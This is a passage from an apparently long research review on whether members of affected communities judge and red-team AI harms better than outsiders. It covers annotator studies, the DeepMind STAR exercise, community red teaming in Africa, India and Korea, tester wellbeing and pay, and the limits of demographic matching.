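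The study also tested newer models. Gemini had given the lowest scores of the four American models in the first study, but its newer version gave the highest, with an average of 9.32 for the ableist comments. A developer who had raised Gemini's scores to correct the old error would have made the new error worse.

### Race and hate speech

According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, early work on hate speech by Waseem (2016) found that amateur raters labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even when both had received training. Larimore and colleagues (2021) found that white raters judged racist language differently from other raters. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal and colleagues (2022) set up three pools of raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. The first two pools rated comments about their own communities differently from the third.

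Sap and colleagues, in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), studied raters' beliefs as well as their identities. Conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Raters like these would miss harms and also flag harmless posts.

The largest recent comparison, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), found that people outside a group called posts about it toxic more often than its members did. The study's 828 raters, all in the United States, judged 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, with three in-group and three out-group raters for each post. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. False alarms, by the in-group's standard, were especially common for posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ people. The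 exception was posts about Asian people, where the out-group more often missed harm. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more alert to prejudice against some groups and now overestimate it.

The question raters were asked may also have contributed. They had to say whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so outsiders were guessing at other people's reactions. It is also more reasonable to treat the in-group's ratings as the standard for this question than for one about what a website should remove.

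### Studies that found little or no gap

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate ten posts each about immigration, religion or gender. Half of the raters had relevant experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. The researchers chose posts that avoided slurs and that someone with direct experience would plausibly read differently, which should have made a gap in harm ratings more likely. But the raters with relevant experience did not rate the posts as more or less harmful than the others did (p = 0.61), and differed only in feeling that the posts had more to do with them.

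This is evidence against a large gap, but a study of this size could easily have missed a modest one. The screening was also crude. In the gender group, any woman counted as having relevant experience, whatever the post was about.

The same study found that people's experience had more effect when they had just been thinking about it. Before rating anything, 60 participants talked to a chatbot about how the topic related to their own lives, and it turned the conversation into a short first-person story that they could reread as they worked. They rated the posts' harm at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.78 among people who skipped this step. The effect was somewhat larger among raters without the experience the researchers had screened for. These raters often drew on other parts of their background, such as their class or the region where they grew up.

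Raters may have inferred from the conversation that the researchers wanted higher ratings. Munir and colleagues doubt this because agreement between raters fell, and such an inference should have pushed everyone's ratings in the same direction. The drop is some evidence against this explanation, but agreement could also have fallen if only some raters responded to what they thought the researchers wanted.

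Dolan (2025), in *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, describes a study from Martinez's (2024) *Analytic Racecraft* in which 306 Black, Latino and White participants rated how racist various anti-immigrant tweets were. White participants saw less racism on average, but people disagreed as much within each racial group as they did across the whole sample. A second study with 301 more participants gave the same result. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because everyone rated each tweet three times and Martinez excluded people whose answers were inconsistent. Political ideology and beliefs about racial inequality explained part of it. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, similarly find that gender and race help to explain split ratings in four datasets, but that some splits are not explained by any grouping of the raters.

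### Why people call an image unsafe

In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images made from prompts designed to produce harmful pictures. Participants scored each image from 0 to 4 for harm to themselves and again for harm to others. They were also invited to comment, since ratings alone don't show what people had in mind. For harm to themselves, women averaged 0.98 and men 0.77, while Black participants averaged 1.09 and white participants 0.70. The differences were smaller for harm to others.

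Recognising insults to their own group was not the main reason women and people of colour rated the images differently from other participants. The researchers tested this by measuring the gap between each person's score for themselves and their score for others. The gap was smaller for women than for men, and this difference barely changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. Removing 200 images about race and nationality made just as little difference to the comparison between white and non-white participants. The study doesn't establish what the main cause was.

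In the 5,372 comments, people often wrote about fear, sadness or disgust, and some treated a badly drawn face as a sign of pain. A language model classified about a quarter of the comments as expressing a moral judgment. Comments about caring for others, equality or purity went with higher harm ratings. Few of these reasons depend on special knowledge of a group, so differences between groups' ratings may partly reflect what people find frightening or wrong.

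### Do the gaps reflect knowledge or values?

A higher harm rating is not necessarily more accurate. Suvarna and colleagues use the in-group's ratings as the standard when they report that outsiders exaggerated harm. If the out-group's ratings were the standard, the same figures would show that insiders were missing harm.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that there is a right answer, at least for hate speech. They distinguish hate from offence, a personal reaction that two people can differ on without either being wrong. Hate speech, in their view, depends on whether a statement contains a stereotype. Stereotypes belong to a whole culture, and researchers can observe and catalogue them, so a reader who fails to see one is mistaken, whatever their personal reaction. The same applies to flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that Asians are high achievers,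 which many readers don't recognise as harmful.

They conclude that groups often disagree about hate speech because they differ in competence. They argue that guidelines cannot make up for a lifetime of experience, so projects should recruit raters who have it and should not treat an informed minority and an uninformed majority as equals.

The opposing view, called perspectivism, treats different ratings as legitimate readings from different social positions. It readily explains the responses of the disabled raters in India and the United States. It works less well for the raters in *Annotators with Attitudes* who held racist beliefs and found African American English toxic, since few people would call that reading as good as any other. That case lends some support to Cercas Curry and colleagues, but they also accept that some people recognise racism and choose to ignore it. A low rating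 could therefore mean either that the rater missed the stereotype or that they agreed with it.

Their case for competence also has weaknesses. They cite Larimore and colleagues as showing that white raters were "far less competent" at identifying anti-Black racism, but that study compared ratings and did not measure who was right. They also attribute to Harding's standpoint theory the claim that raters can largely be competent only within their own experience, but Harding thought that men could achieve a feminist standpoint.

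Their argument applies to whether a stereotype is present, but most of these studies asked how bad a comment was. They accept that the strength of a reaction is subjective, so a disabled person who rates a comment 9 and a non-disabled person who rates it 7 may both have recognised the stereotype. If each culture defines its own stereotypes, a remark could also be ableist in Ohio and harmless in Delhi, in which case neither group of disabled raters lacked competence.

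### Checking ratings against facts

Some judgments of harm can be checked against facts. For example, a person who reads a Chicago post as a plan for retaliation expects violence, so researchers could record such judgments and see later whose were right. This would work only if nobody acted on the warnings, because an outreach worker who prevented the violence would make a correct warning look like a false alarm. For old posts, researchers could instead ask the writers what they meant.

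Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, ran a similar study of emotions. They asked 123 people to supply a total of 729 of their own social media posts and label the emotions each one expressed. Other people then guessed the emotions. Those who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while those who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28. The difference was statistically significant, so shared background helped, but only a little. Five language models averaged 0.40, which suggests that it is possible to identify the emotions without sharing the writer's background.

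*The Marley Hypothesis*, a study in *Psychological Science*, tested whether students could tell true statements about past racism from invented ones. Black students at two historically Black universities did better than white students at a midwestern university. They also perceived more racism, and the difference in knowledge statistically accounted for part of this gap. The study is some of the best evidence that knowledge matters, because the history questions had right answers. It doesn't prove that ignorance caused the white students' lower ratings, since people who already care about racism may read more about its history.

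Ableist remarks also often rest on factual mistakes. One comment in the first disability study claimed that blind people cannot get light-sensitive migraines. A disabled rater explained that many legally blind people have some vision. Researchers could test whether non-disabled raters know this, and whether those who know it score the comment higher. Phutane and colleagues defined a toxic comment partly as one likely to make people leave a discussion, so a toxicity rating is partly a prediction. A website could check how often disabled users stop posting after receiving such comments and compare the results with the ratings from disabled and non-disabled raters.

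Many harms have no outcome this clear. If a patronising compliment leaves someone feeling belittled but doesn't change what they do, the only evidence of harm may be what they say about it.

### Explaining the harm to outsiders

If outsiders rate a comment as less harmful because they don't understand it, a good explanation should change their minds. A study could test this by having outsiders score a comment, read an insider's reasons and then score it again. A comparison group would read equally confident reasons that insiders considered wrong, to check whether people were just being polite or agreeing with whatever they read. Both groups would then score new comments without help. Outsiders should do better on these only if they had learned from the reasons rather than just deferred to them.

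Asking outsiders to restate the insider's reasons would also help. Someone who can do this accurately enough to satisfy the insider, and still rates the harm as low, probably has different values. A sexist manager might restate the reasons accurately and still reject them, so a failure to persuade doesn't show that both views are equally good.

Researchers have come close to running this test. Phutane and colleagues collected hundreds of written explanations of ableism, but compared them with the models' explanations instead of testing them on the non-disabled raters. Munir and colleagues showed participants the reasons given by people who had disagreed with them and asked for a written reflection, but not a new rating.

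Suvarna and colleagues offer a rougher version of this comparison. They added an earlier comment and a reply to many of their posts, which gave raters inside and outside the affected group more context. Disagreement between the two sets of raters fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups. However, a language model wrote the added comments, which may have given raters something new to disagree about.

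### Asking insiders separately

Insiders who share a real ability to recognise a harm should tend to agree about it even if they have never discussed the case, and should agree with each other more than outsiders do. The two Chicago experts met this standard for aggression, agreeing with each other more than the students did. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) asked people to identify emotions in tweets, including some in African American English. In-group raters also agreed with each other more than out-group raters did, but the differences were small, at most 0.07 on the kappa scale for any emotion. The participants in Martinez's study did not meet the standard at all.

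Even when insiders largely agree, they may share a mistaken belief, as in Srinivasan's example of domestic violence. Their agreement is more convincing when they give the same specific reason, such as naming the same dead rapper in a drawing, and someone can check it.

Raters may also disagree because a short post does not contain enough information to judge it. With reclaimed slurs, for example, much depends on who is speaking. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* had 21 people judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement was close to chance, at 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing whether the writer belonged to the community would not have settled much. When raters said whether they would report each post, agreement was still only 0.18 if they were to assume the writer was a member and 0.15 if they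 were to assume the writer was not. In interviews, raters traced their views of these words to their own families and histories, and more context about the writer would not remove those differences.

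## What has community-led red teaming found, and what does it cost the people who do it?

In a rating study, researchers usually choose the material, so raters cannot report a harm that nobody thought to include. Red teamers have more freedom because they use the system themselves and try to make it fail. In community-led red teaming, members of an affected community also choose what to test and judge what counts as a failure. Such projects have found harms that standard safety categories leave out. But few have had outsiders test or judge the same things, so it is hard to tell how much the community's knowledge contributed. The best comparison comes from a company-designed project.

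### Matching judges to the harm

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming exercise at Google DeepMind. The rules came from a company content policy, so the exercise was not community-led. A program generated instructions telling each tester which rule to make a chatbot break and, for some rules, which group to target. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States held 8,360 conversations with the chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each.

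The researchers then matched judges to harms. Medical professionals judged the conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. If a tester had tried to elicit hate speech about Black women, the judges were normally Black women. Two judges scored each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their scores. If their scores differed by two or more points, a third matched person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations and gave another score.

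To see what difference matching made, the team deliberately gave some conversations to people outside the targeted group.

| Share of conversations judged to break the rule | In-group judges | Out-group judges | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

In-group judges reported more hate speech, but the difference for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. The paper's text gives the combined out-group rate as 30%, while its table gives 39%. The lower figure would make the overall gap look much larger, but neither can be the average of two rates of 41%, so the real gap may be smaller than even the table suggests.

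In this comparison, in-group and out-group judges also mostly rated different conversations. In-group judges alone saw 59% of the conversations, out-group judges alone saw 24%, and both saw 17%. The instructions stated that a group's own members are best placed to assess harm to it, which could have made in-group judges more willing to report harm.

The judges' written explanations suggest that the two groups were looking for different things. In-group judges more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Out-group judges more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they were more likely to excuse the chatbot if it had added a disclaimer. The nine-point gap for hate speech is therefore a net figure. Out-group judges may have missed more than nine conversations per hundred that in-group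 judges would have flagged, while flagging others that in-group judges would have accepted.

Weidinger and colleagues expected insiders to be good attackers too, since people tend to know the insults aimed at their own group. They assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders. Insiders got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders. Insiders got it to break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant.

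This may be because attacking and judging require different amounts of knowledge. An attacker needs only one stereotype that works, and outsiders know the famous ones, whereas a judge has to recognise whatever the chatbot says. The detailed instructions may also have left insiders little room to use what they knew, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that specialists can find such instructions restrictive.

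Because the instructions varied race and gender together, the team could see that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a pattern that did not show up when race and gender were considered separately. But the team could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as it wanted, so matching was hardest for some of the groups that might have needed it.

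### What arbitration adds

Judges agreed only moderately, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The arbitrators seldom sided entirely with one judge. In one case, a chatbot responded to a user's complaint about racism by mentioning racism from white women and adding that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator accepted part of each judge's argument but decided that the chatbot had acknowledged the user's experience and that its last remark countered a stereotype rather than spreading one.

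The explanations also showed that some disputes had little to do with knowledge of a group. Judges disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes "promotes" them, and about whether bull riding is a dangerous activity. A clearer rule would do more to settle these disagreements than a better-matched judge. Nobody tested whether the arbitrators' verdicts were more accurate than the scores they reviewed. The project kept all three scores, which leaves open how to combine them.

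### Image models in Ghana, Nigeria and India

A company can test its products in many languages and still apply one idea of harm in all of them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes testing a model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The team concludes that future tests should account for differences in language and also redefine harms for different political and cultural contexts.

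In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) let people in four places do some of this redefining. They worked with universities in Cape Coast, Ghana; Kano, Nigeria; and the Indian cities of Mangalore, Karnataka, and Phagwara, Punjab. At least 524 students took part. The students described a picture, looked at 12 images from a range of models, and submitted any image they considered harmful, with an explanation. They made 26,139 submissions.

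At a workshop in Nigeria, some participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft. The submission form had no category for this harm, or for many of those submitted later. Participants in India objected to pictures of people wearing sandals in a temple and of peacocks kept as pets, which Indian law forbids. One asked for a picture of a child greeting elders respectfully and got one of a handshake, but the child should have touched the elders' feet. In Ghana, participants flagged pictures of a man waving with his left hand, which is rude there, and of Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which is taboo.

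Rastogi and colleagues call this "normative dissonance", a mismatch between the harms that safety guidelines list and what a community considers wrong. Participants also reported mistakes about their cultures. A model asked for a picture of Diwali drew Holi, a different festival, and another picture showed the goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of her traditional veena. A request for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people produced a white man operating on a sheep. Anyone can see that the surgeon picture is wrong, but someone who has never celebrated Diwali might not notice that a picture shows Holi instead.

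ShieldGemma 2, an automatic filter, passed 55.5% of the submitted images as safe. It checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so an image of a cat's eye falls outside its scope. But it also passed 85% of the images that participants had labelled sexually explicit. It may have failed to detect sexual content it was designed to catch, or the participants may have had stricter standards of modesty than its developers.

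### What the comparison with an open challenge shows

Rastogi and colleagues compared their results with Adversarial Nibbler, an open online challenge that used the same interface. It attracted 3,025 submissions from 104 people, of whom an estimated 57% lived in North America. Only 83 prompts overlapped between the two collections. The four university projects covered a wider range of food, places, rituals and customs, while the cultural references in the online challenge leaned towards art. One person wrote much of the online material that had no counterpart in the university projects, so the content of an open challenge can depend heavily on who takes part.

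Still, 74% of the online prompts mentioned something specific to a culture, compared with 58% of the students' prompts. The students also had training, payment and regular feedback from supervisors and researchers, who encouraged them to draw on their own lives and surroundings. With the same support, the online participants might have covered a wider range too.

The project cannot show what a generalist overseer would have missed, because outsiders did not rate the same images. It also does not show how many other people in Kano would object to the cat's eye. Supervisors checked the submissions, but the students had a reason to submit borderline cases, because those in India had weekly quotas and those in Ghana and Nigeria were paid per prompt. The collection contains only images that somebody considered harmful, so it cannot show how often the students would have passed a harmless one.

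The students weren't always insiders. One submission was about chewing gum in Singapore, and others were about ethnic or religious groups to which the student may not have belonged. University students are also younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours. The researchers used a language model to sort the written comments into themes, and acknowledge that it may have missed some non-Western ones.

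Even if everyone in Kano found the picture ominous, a model shouldn't necessarily refuse to draw a cat's eye, because a vet there might need one. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what developers should do about such cases. Knowing the local meaning would help a developer warn users or offer an alternative, but someone would still have to decide how much the offence should count.

### Stereotypes about regional universities in South Korea

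In South Korea, many people look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which are known by the derogatory word *jibangdae*. The prejudice can pass for a fair judgment of merit because admission is competitive, although family money and where a student grows up also affect who gets in. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 current and former students of these universities. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to classify.

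Participants considered much more than insults harmful. The behaviour they identified most often, 35 times in 81 responses, was an unstated assumption that students at regional universities were inferior. They also objected when a chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life and advised the student to overcome it alone, which an outsider might consider practical. Some safe answers annoyed them too, and one participant said that hearing the same one repeatedly felt hypocritical.

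Participants believed that their experience made them better testers. A private tutor based a test on what older students had told him about parents who wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. Another participant argued that people who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask deeper questions. That may be true, but the study had no outsiders to compare them with, and Kim and colleagues gave everyone optional templates. Weidinger and colleagues did compare insiders with outsiders, and the insiders were no better at breaking the assigned rule. However, their participants had less freedom than Kim and colleagues' did, and a count of successes does not measure how subtle or realistic the successes were. A fairer test would give both groups the same freedom and have judges score the results without knowing who had produced them.

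Kim and colleagues cite the DeepMind exercise as showing that insiders rate the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders do. That overstates the evidence, since only 17% of the conversations in that comparison had judges from both groups.

Participants had particular trouble judging answers that supported a stereotype with statistics or a logical argument. Many felt hurt by these answers but classified them as safe because they thought a professional should set personal feelings aside. Some began to wonder whether the chatbot was right. In-group judges may therefore understate a harm when they have partly accepted the prejudice. Milanovich sees the same risk in polling an oppressed group about its own situation.

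### Faith leaders and a chatbot

Many people take grief, guilt or a failing marriage to a priest, rabbi or imam instead of a therapist, and some now take these problems to a chatbot. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, invited 11 religious leaders from the Seattle area (four Jewish, three Muslim and four Christian) to spend a day testing ChatGPT at Microsoft Research. Working alone and in mixed teams, the leaders tried 738 prompts across 126 scenarios they had developed themselves.

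Participants found the chatbot's results better than they had expected, and a mufti (an Islamic legal scholar) praised the sources it used on child custody. But it offered to pray for a priest and refused to pray for a rabbi on the same team. It accepted corrections even when the corrections were wrong, and it tended to give a single answer where a religious tradition holds several. Participants also noticed that its follow-up questions never directed users to clergy or a congregation.

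Several of their concerns were about relationships more than individual statements. They worried that an abusive husband might use a chatbot's religious "ruling" to control his wife, and that someone in crisis might withdraw from a congregation because the chatbot was always available. They also objected to "agnostic support", meaning comfort that ignores the user's faith. Telling a person terrified of damnation that hell is just an opinion may make the distress worse.

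Lutz and Weyl then ran 671 prompts based on the workshop through an older model, GPT-4o. They scored the responses with a standard Microsoft tool for detecting hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only 13% scored above zero in any of these categories. The tool flagged nothing in an exchange about running up credit card debt to prepare for the end of the world, or in exchanges suggesting religious psychosis. It did flag a response about matam, a Shia mourning ritual, that a participant had considered fairly balanced.

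Many of the prompts were ordinary questions about theology, and nobody established how many of the responses were harmful, so the 13% figure does not mean that the tool missed 87% of the harms. The individual cases are better evidence because they show the tool missing kinds of harm it was never built to detect.

Lutz and Weyl measured four of the leaders' concerns directly by writing scoring guides for a language model to apply. The model scored 46.9% of responses as acknowledging the user's faith and 22.7% as suggesting turning to other people for help. Lutz checked a sample of 120 scores herself, but this doesn't show whether the faith leaders would have scored the responses the same way.

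Believers may also want something different from what their clergy want for them. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes a related project in which researchers at four American universities collected 11,250 ratings from 1,125 adults on whether they expected religion to appear in answers to ethical and personal questions. The researchers recommend that chatbots recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them, because too much religion could feel like proselytising. A faith leader can explain what an answer gets wrong about a tradition, but is less obviously the right person to decide how often a chatbot should bring up religion.

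### What the work does to testers

Red teamers have to draw out harmful material as well as read it, and testers from a targeted group have to draw out attacks on people like themselves. Kim and colleagues gave their participants psychological questionnaires before and after the 45 minutes. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

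| Measure | Change after red teaming | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

Collective self-esteem is how people feel about a group they belong to and how they think others see it. After taking part, participants had a lower opinion of their group's standing, but the questionnaires did not detect a drop in their individual self-esteem. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a small drop in individual self-esteem, and the fall in collective self-esteem was only just significant (p = 0.049).

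Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though screening had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. One described a pounding heart, and others felt shame or feared for their future. Several thought the chatbot's output reflected what people privately believed, and one said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

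Failed attacks could also hurt the people making them. Some participants felt relieved when the chatbot defended people like them. But one man, whose attempts all failed, was ashamed of using his own experiences to try to get a chatbot to agree that he was inferior.

Most participants nevertheless spoke well of the experience, and 14 of them wanted more time. They said they felt proud of their skill, felt they were protecting other people, and had become more critical of chatbots. These feelings may well be genuine, though people can be reluctant to disappoint researchers who have just spent two hours with them. The study had no control group or follow-up, so it cannot show whether outsiders testing the same stereotype would have suffered less or whether the distress lasted.

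A larger project suggests that needing support is not unusual. Rastogi and colleagues paid for a mental health counsellor at their site in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service. Some might have welcomed free counselling whatever they were working on, so the red teaming may not have been the reason for every visit. Students at the other three sites got practical advice and a list of outside resources.

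Automating the attacks would spare people from writing them, but someone still has to judge the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) warns that people who review the output of automated red teaming face exposure similar to that of people who do red teaming by hand.

Matching also sends hateful material about a group to members of that group, and if few are available, the same people will see a lot of it. A scheme that relies on matched overseers would therefore need to limit how much each one sees and reserve their time for cases where their knowledge is likely to change the verdict.

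Kim and colleagues suggest several other protections. Organisers could count a good answer from the chatbot as an achievement, so that testers do not succeed only when it insults them. They could also explain beforehand that a chatbot's output does not represent society's judgement, and offer care for some time afterwards. The Korean study already included a break with guided breathing, a debriefing, monitoring for distress and full pay for anyone who stopped early. The researchers did not test these measures separately, so it is unclear which helped.

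### Pay and epistemic exploitation

In 2016 the philosopher Nora Berenstain introduced the term "epistemic exploitation" for cases where privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about their oppression. She describes this work as unrecognised, unpaid, emotionally taxing and coerced. It takes time away from other things, and people who refuse to do it face consequences. The listener is often sceptical at first, so the person explaining has to prove the harm as well as describe it.

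Red teaming has no settled employment standards. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that red teaming's practices and organisational structures are still forming, which may be one reason employment terms vary so much.

| Project | People | Payment | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | 313 testers and judges | At least the local living wage, by time worked | Rest and the option to withdraw |
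| Rastogi and colleagues | At least 524 students | $120–150 on average, for a project of 12 weeks | Advice and resources, with a counsellor in Punjab |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 testers | $38 for 2 to 2.5 hours | Screening, monitoring, debriefing and access to counselling |
| Lutz and Weyl | 11 faith leaders | None, but meals | Breaks and no quotas |

None of these is a clear case of epistemic exploitation, because people volunteered and could leave. But parts of Berenstain's description still apply, especially the emotional strain. The faith leaders also worked without pay. Lutz and Weyl explain that many clergy cannot accept money, that they wanted to treat everyone equally, and that unpaid participation is normal at interfaith events. These are good reasons, but the company hosting the workshop could perhaps have supported a charity the participants chose.

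How people are paid matters as well as how much. Paying by the prompt rewards speed and volume, and may encourage people to keep going when they should stop. Weidinger and colleagues paid by the hour so nobody had a reason to rush. Their exercise took 3,236 hours, almost exactly half of it spent on judging. That comes to about 23 minutes per conversation, which suggests a company could afford to pay matched judges properly for a sample of its system's output but not for all of it.

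Fair pay would not fully answer Berenstain's complaint, which is partly about people asking others to teach them what they could have learned themselves. No one should have to provoke insults from a model to establish that a well-known slur is offensive. Developers could start with what members of a community have already written or said in public, then pay them to work on the questions that remain.

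### Whether anyone fixes the problems

Some of the Korean participants put up with the hurt because they hoped their work would improve AI. That depends on what developers do with the results. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study for Data & Society and its partner, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, drew on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. It found that organisations rarely told outside testers what they had done about the problems reported. One contract tester heard that developers might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters, and thought the content policy might change too, but he never learned whether either happened.

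One practitioner said that a single striking example is not enough to change a company's policy, because colleagues push back. Staff have to find similar examples and check whether they resemble a harm the company already recognises. If they don't, somebody has to create a new label, which he called an "excruciatingly long and drawn-out process". Unfamiliar harms, such as many of those reported in Ghana and India, are likely to need new labels.

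Asking for more examples is a sensible way to find out how common a problem is. But if the company asks the same community to supply them, it recreates the burden Berenstain describes, in which people have to prove a harm repeatedly before anyone acts.

Even when people agree on a problem, it can be hard to fix. Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers often adjust the filters around it or have software rewrite users' requests. For example, some systems add a race or gender to a request for a picture of a doctor, so that the doctors vary. Correcting a missed harm this way can create another failure. Singh and colleagues link this technique to the controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers.

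Communities also tend to be brought in late. At the public events Singh and colleagues describe, people tested finished systems and had no direct say in those still under development. Lutz and Weyl borrow the term "participatory ceiling" for this kind of limit, where a community can report a problem but the developer decides what to do about it. They see a similar weakness in bias bounties, schemes that invite users to report biased results, because developers tend to fit these reports into categories they already use. Members of the organisation Queer in AI have worked on redesigning these schemes so that communities can shape the process.

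Lutz and Weyl propose leaving communities with tools they can reuse without a company's permission. Their audit cost less than $30 to run, so a congregation could repeat it whenever a new model came out. Repeating it would show whether the answers had changed, but it would not oblige anyone to change them. Independent testers in the United States also risk losing their accounts or being sued if they break a company's terms of service, according to Singh and colleagues, which is a problem for audits that users start themselves.

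One practitioner said in an interview that companies should publish as many of their red-teaming results as they safely could. Publication would pressure developers, but it could also help attackers or tempt companies to run easier tests. A company could avoid most of these risks by privately telling the people who found each problem whether it had made a change and, if not, why.

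## Is group membership a reliable sign of the relevant knowledge?

Many schemes, including Google DeepMind's red-teaming exercise, match people to harms by demographic label, partly because it is cheap. Recruitment platforms already hold people's age, sex and ethnicity, so a researcher can filter by them in minutes. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, note that collecting each rater's values costs much more, and they consider demographic groups a useful substitute.

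A group label can be wrong, since people sometimes lie about who they are to get paid work. It can also be too broad. "Disabled", for example, covers people in India and the United States who judged the same remarks very differently. Someone can also belong to the group but lack the relevant knowledge. Táíwò is Black, but he did not grow up in the kind of neighbourhood Helen wanted him to write about.

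Suppose 30% of a group's members recognise a certain insult, compared with 5% of everyone else. Members are six times as likely to know it, but 70% of overseers chosen for their membership would still miss it. If the group is a tenth of the population, outsiders who recognise the insult also outnumber members who do (4.5% of the population against 3%), and selecting only members would exclude all of those outsiders.

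### Group averages and individual raters

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its individual members. Imagine that ten people rate how harmful a comment is:

| | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 |
| Group B | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 |

Group A's average rating is one point higher than Group B's, but in 8 of the 25 possible pairings of a member of A with a member of B, the member of A gives the lower rating. The variance of all ten ratings is 4.25, and the gap between the averages accounts for only 0.25 of that. Group membership therefore explains about 6% of the variation, and the rest is between people in the same group.

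Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much knowing a rater's group helps to predict their ratings. They used a sample of 22,360 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, which 5,002 people in the United States had rated for toxicity, about 22 comments each. They trained a program to predict whether a given rater would call a given comment toxic.

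The program used one language model to process comments for all raters, then a separate layer for each rater that learned how that person judged them. Between the two, the researchers added a layer shared by all raters in the same group. If people in a group judge comments in a similar way, this layer should learn the pattern and improve the predictions. The researchers tried grouping people by gender, age, education and sexual orientation. For comparison, they also assigned people to groups at random, because adding a layer might improve predictions even if the groups were unrelated to how people judged comments.

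The scores for gender are typical. They run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to toxic and harmless labels.

| Raters | No group layer | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The real groups never gave significantly better predictions than random groups or no groups at all.

The result shows only that group membership added little to what the program had already learned from each rater's own labels. An organisation recruiting strangers has no such labels, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that a group average can be a reasonable first guess. Their data covered toxicity of every kind, but they expect group membership to matter more when the comments are about the groups in question, which is the situation that matched overseers are for.

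### What later studies found

In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five sets of ratings by 2,614 people in total, along with each rater's race, age, gender and education. Including these traits improved predictions for people whose ratings were in the training data, but mostly for those with a combination of traits that nobody else shared, which therefore identified them individually. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, including the traits made almost no difference.

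That is stronger evidence against relying on labels, though again the texts were mostly not about the raters' own groups. Four of the five datasets had about 500 raters or fewer, a small number for learning how, say, older Black women with degrees tend to judge things. The researchers acknowledge that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found the opposite: demographic information improved predictions more than the individual rater's identity did.

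*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a strong demographic signal, especially for age, in the toxicity ratings that the 2023 study sampled. The two findings are compatible because groups can differ clearly on average, as A and B do above, even when knowing someone's group reveals little about that person.

Saakyan and colleagues analysed eight datasets of safety ratings. On average, raters' demographic traits and the part of the world they came from each accounted for about 5% of the differences between raters. But they also estimate that about 10% of the items were culturally sensitive, meaning that a pool of raters without the right cultural backgrounds would probably rate them safe when people from some culture would not. The effect of background may therefore be small for most items but large for a few.

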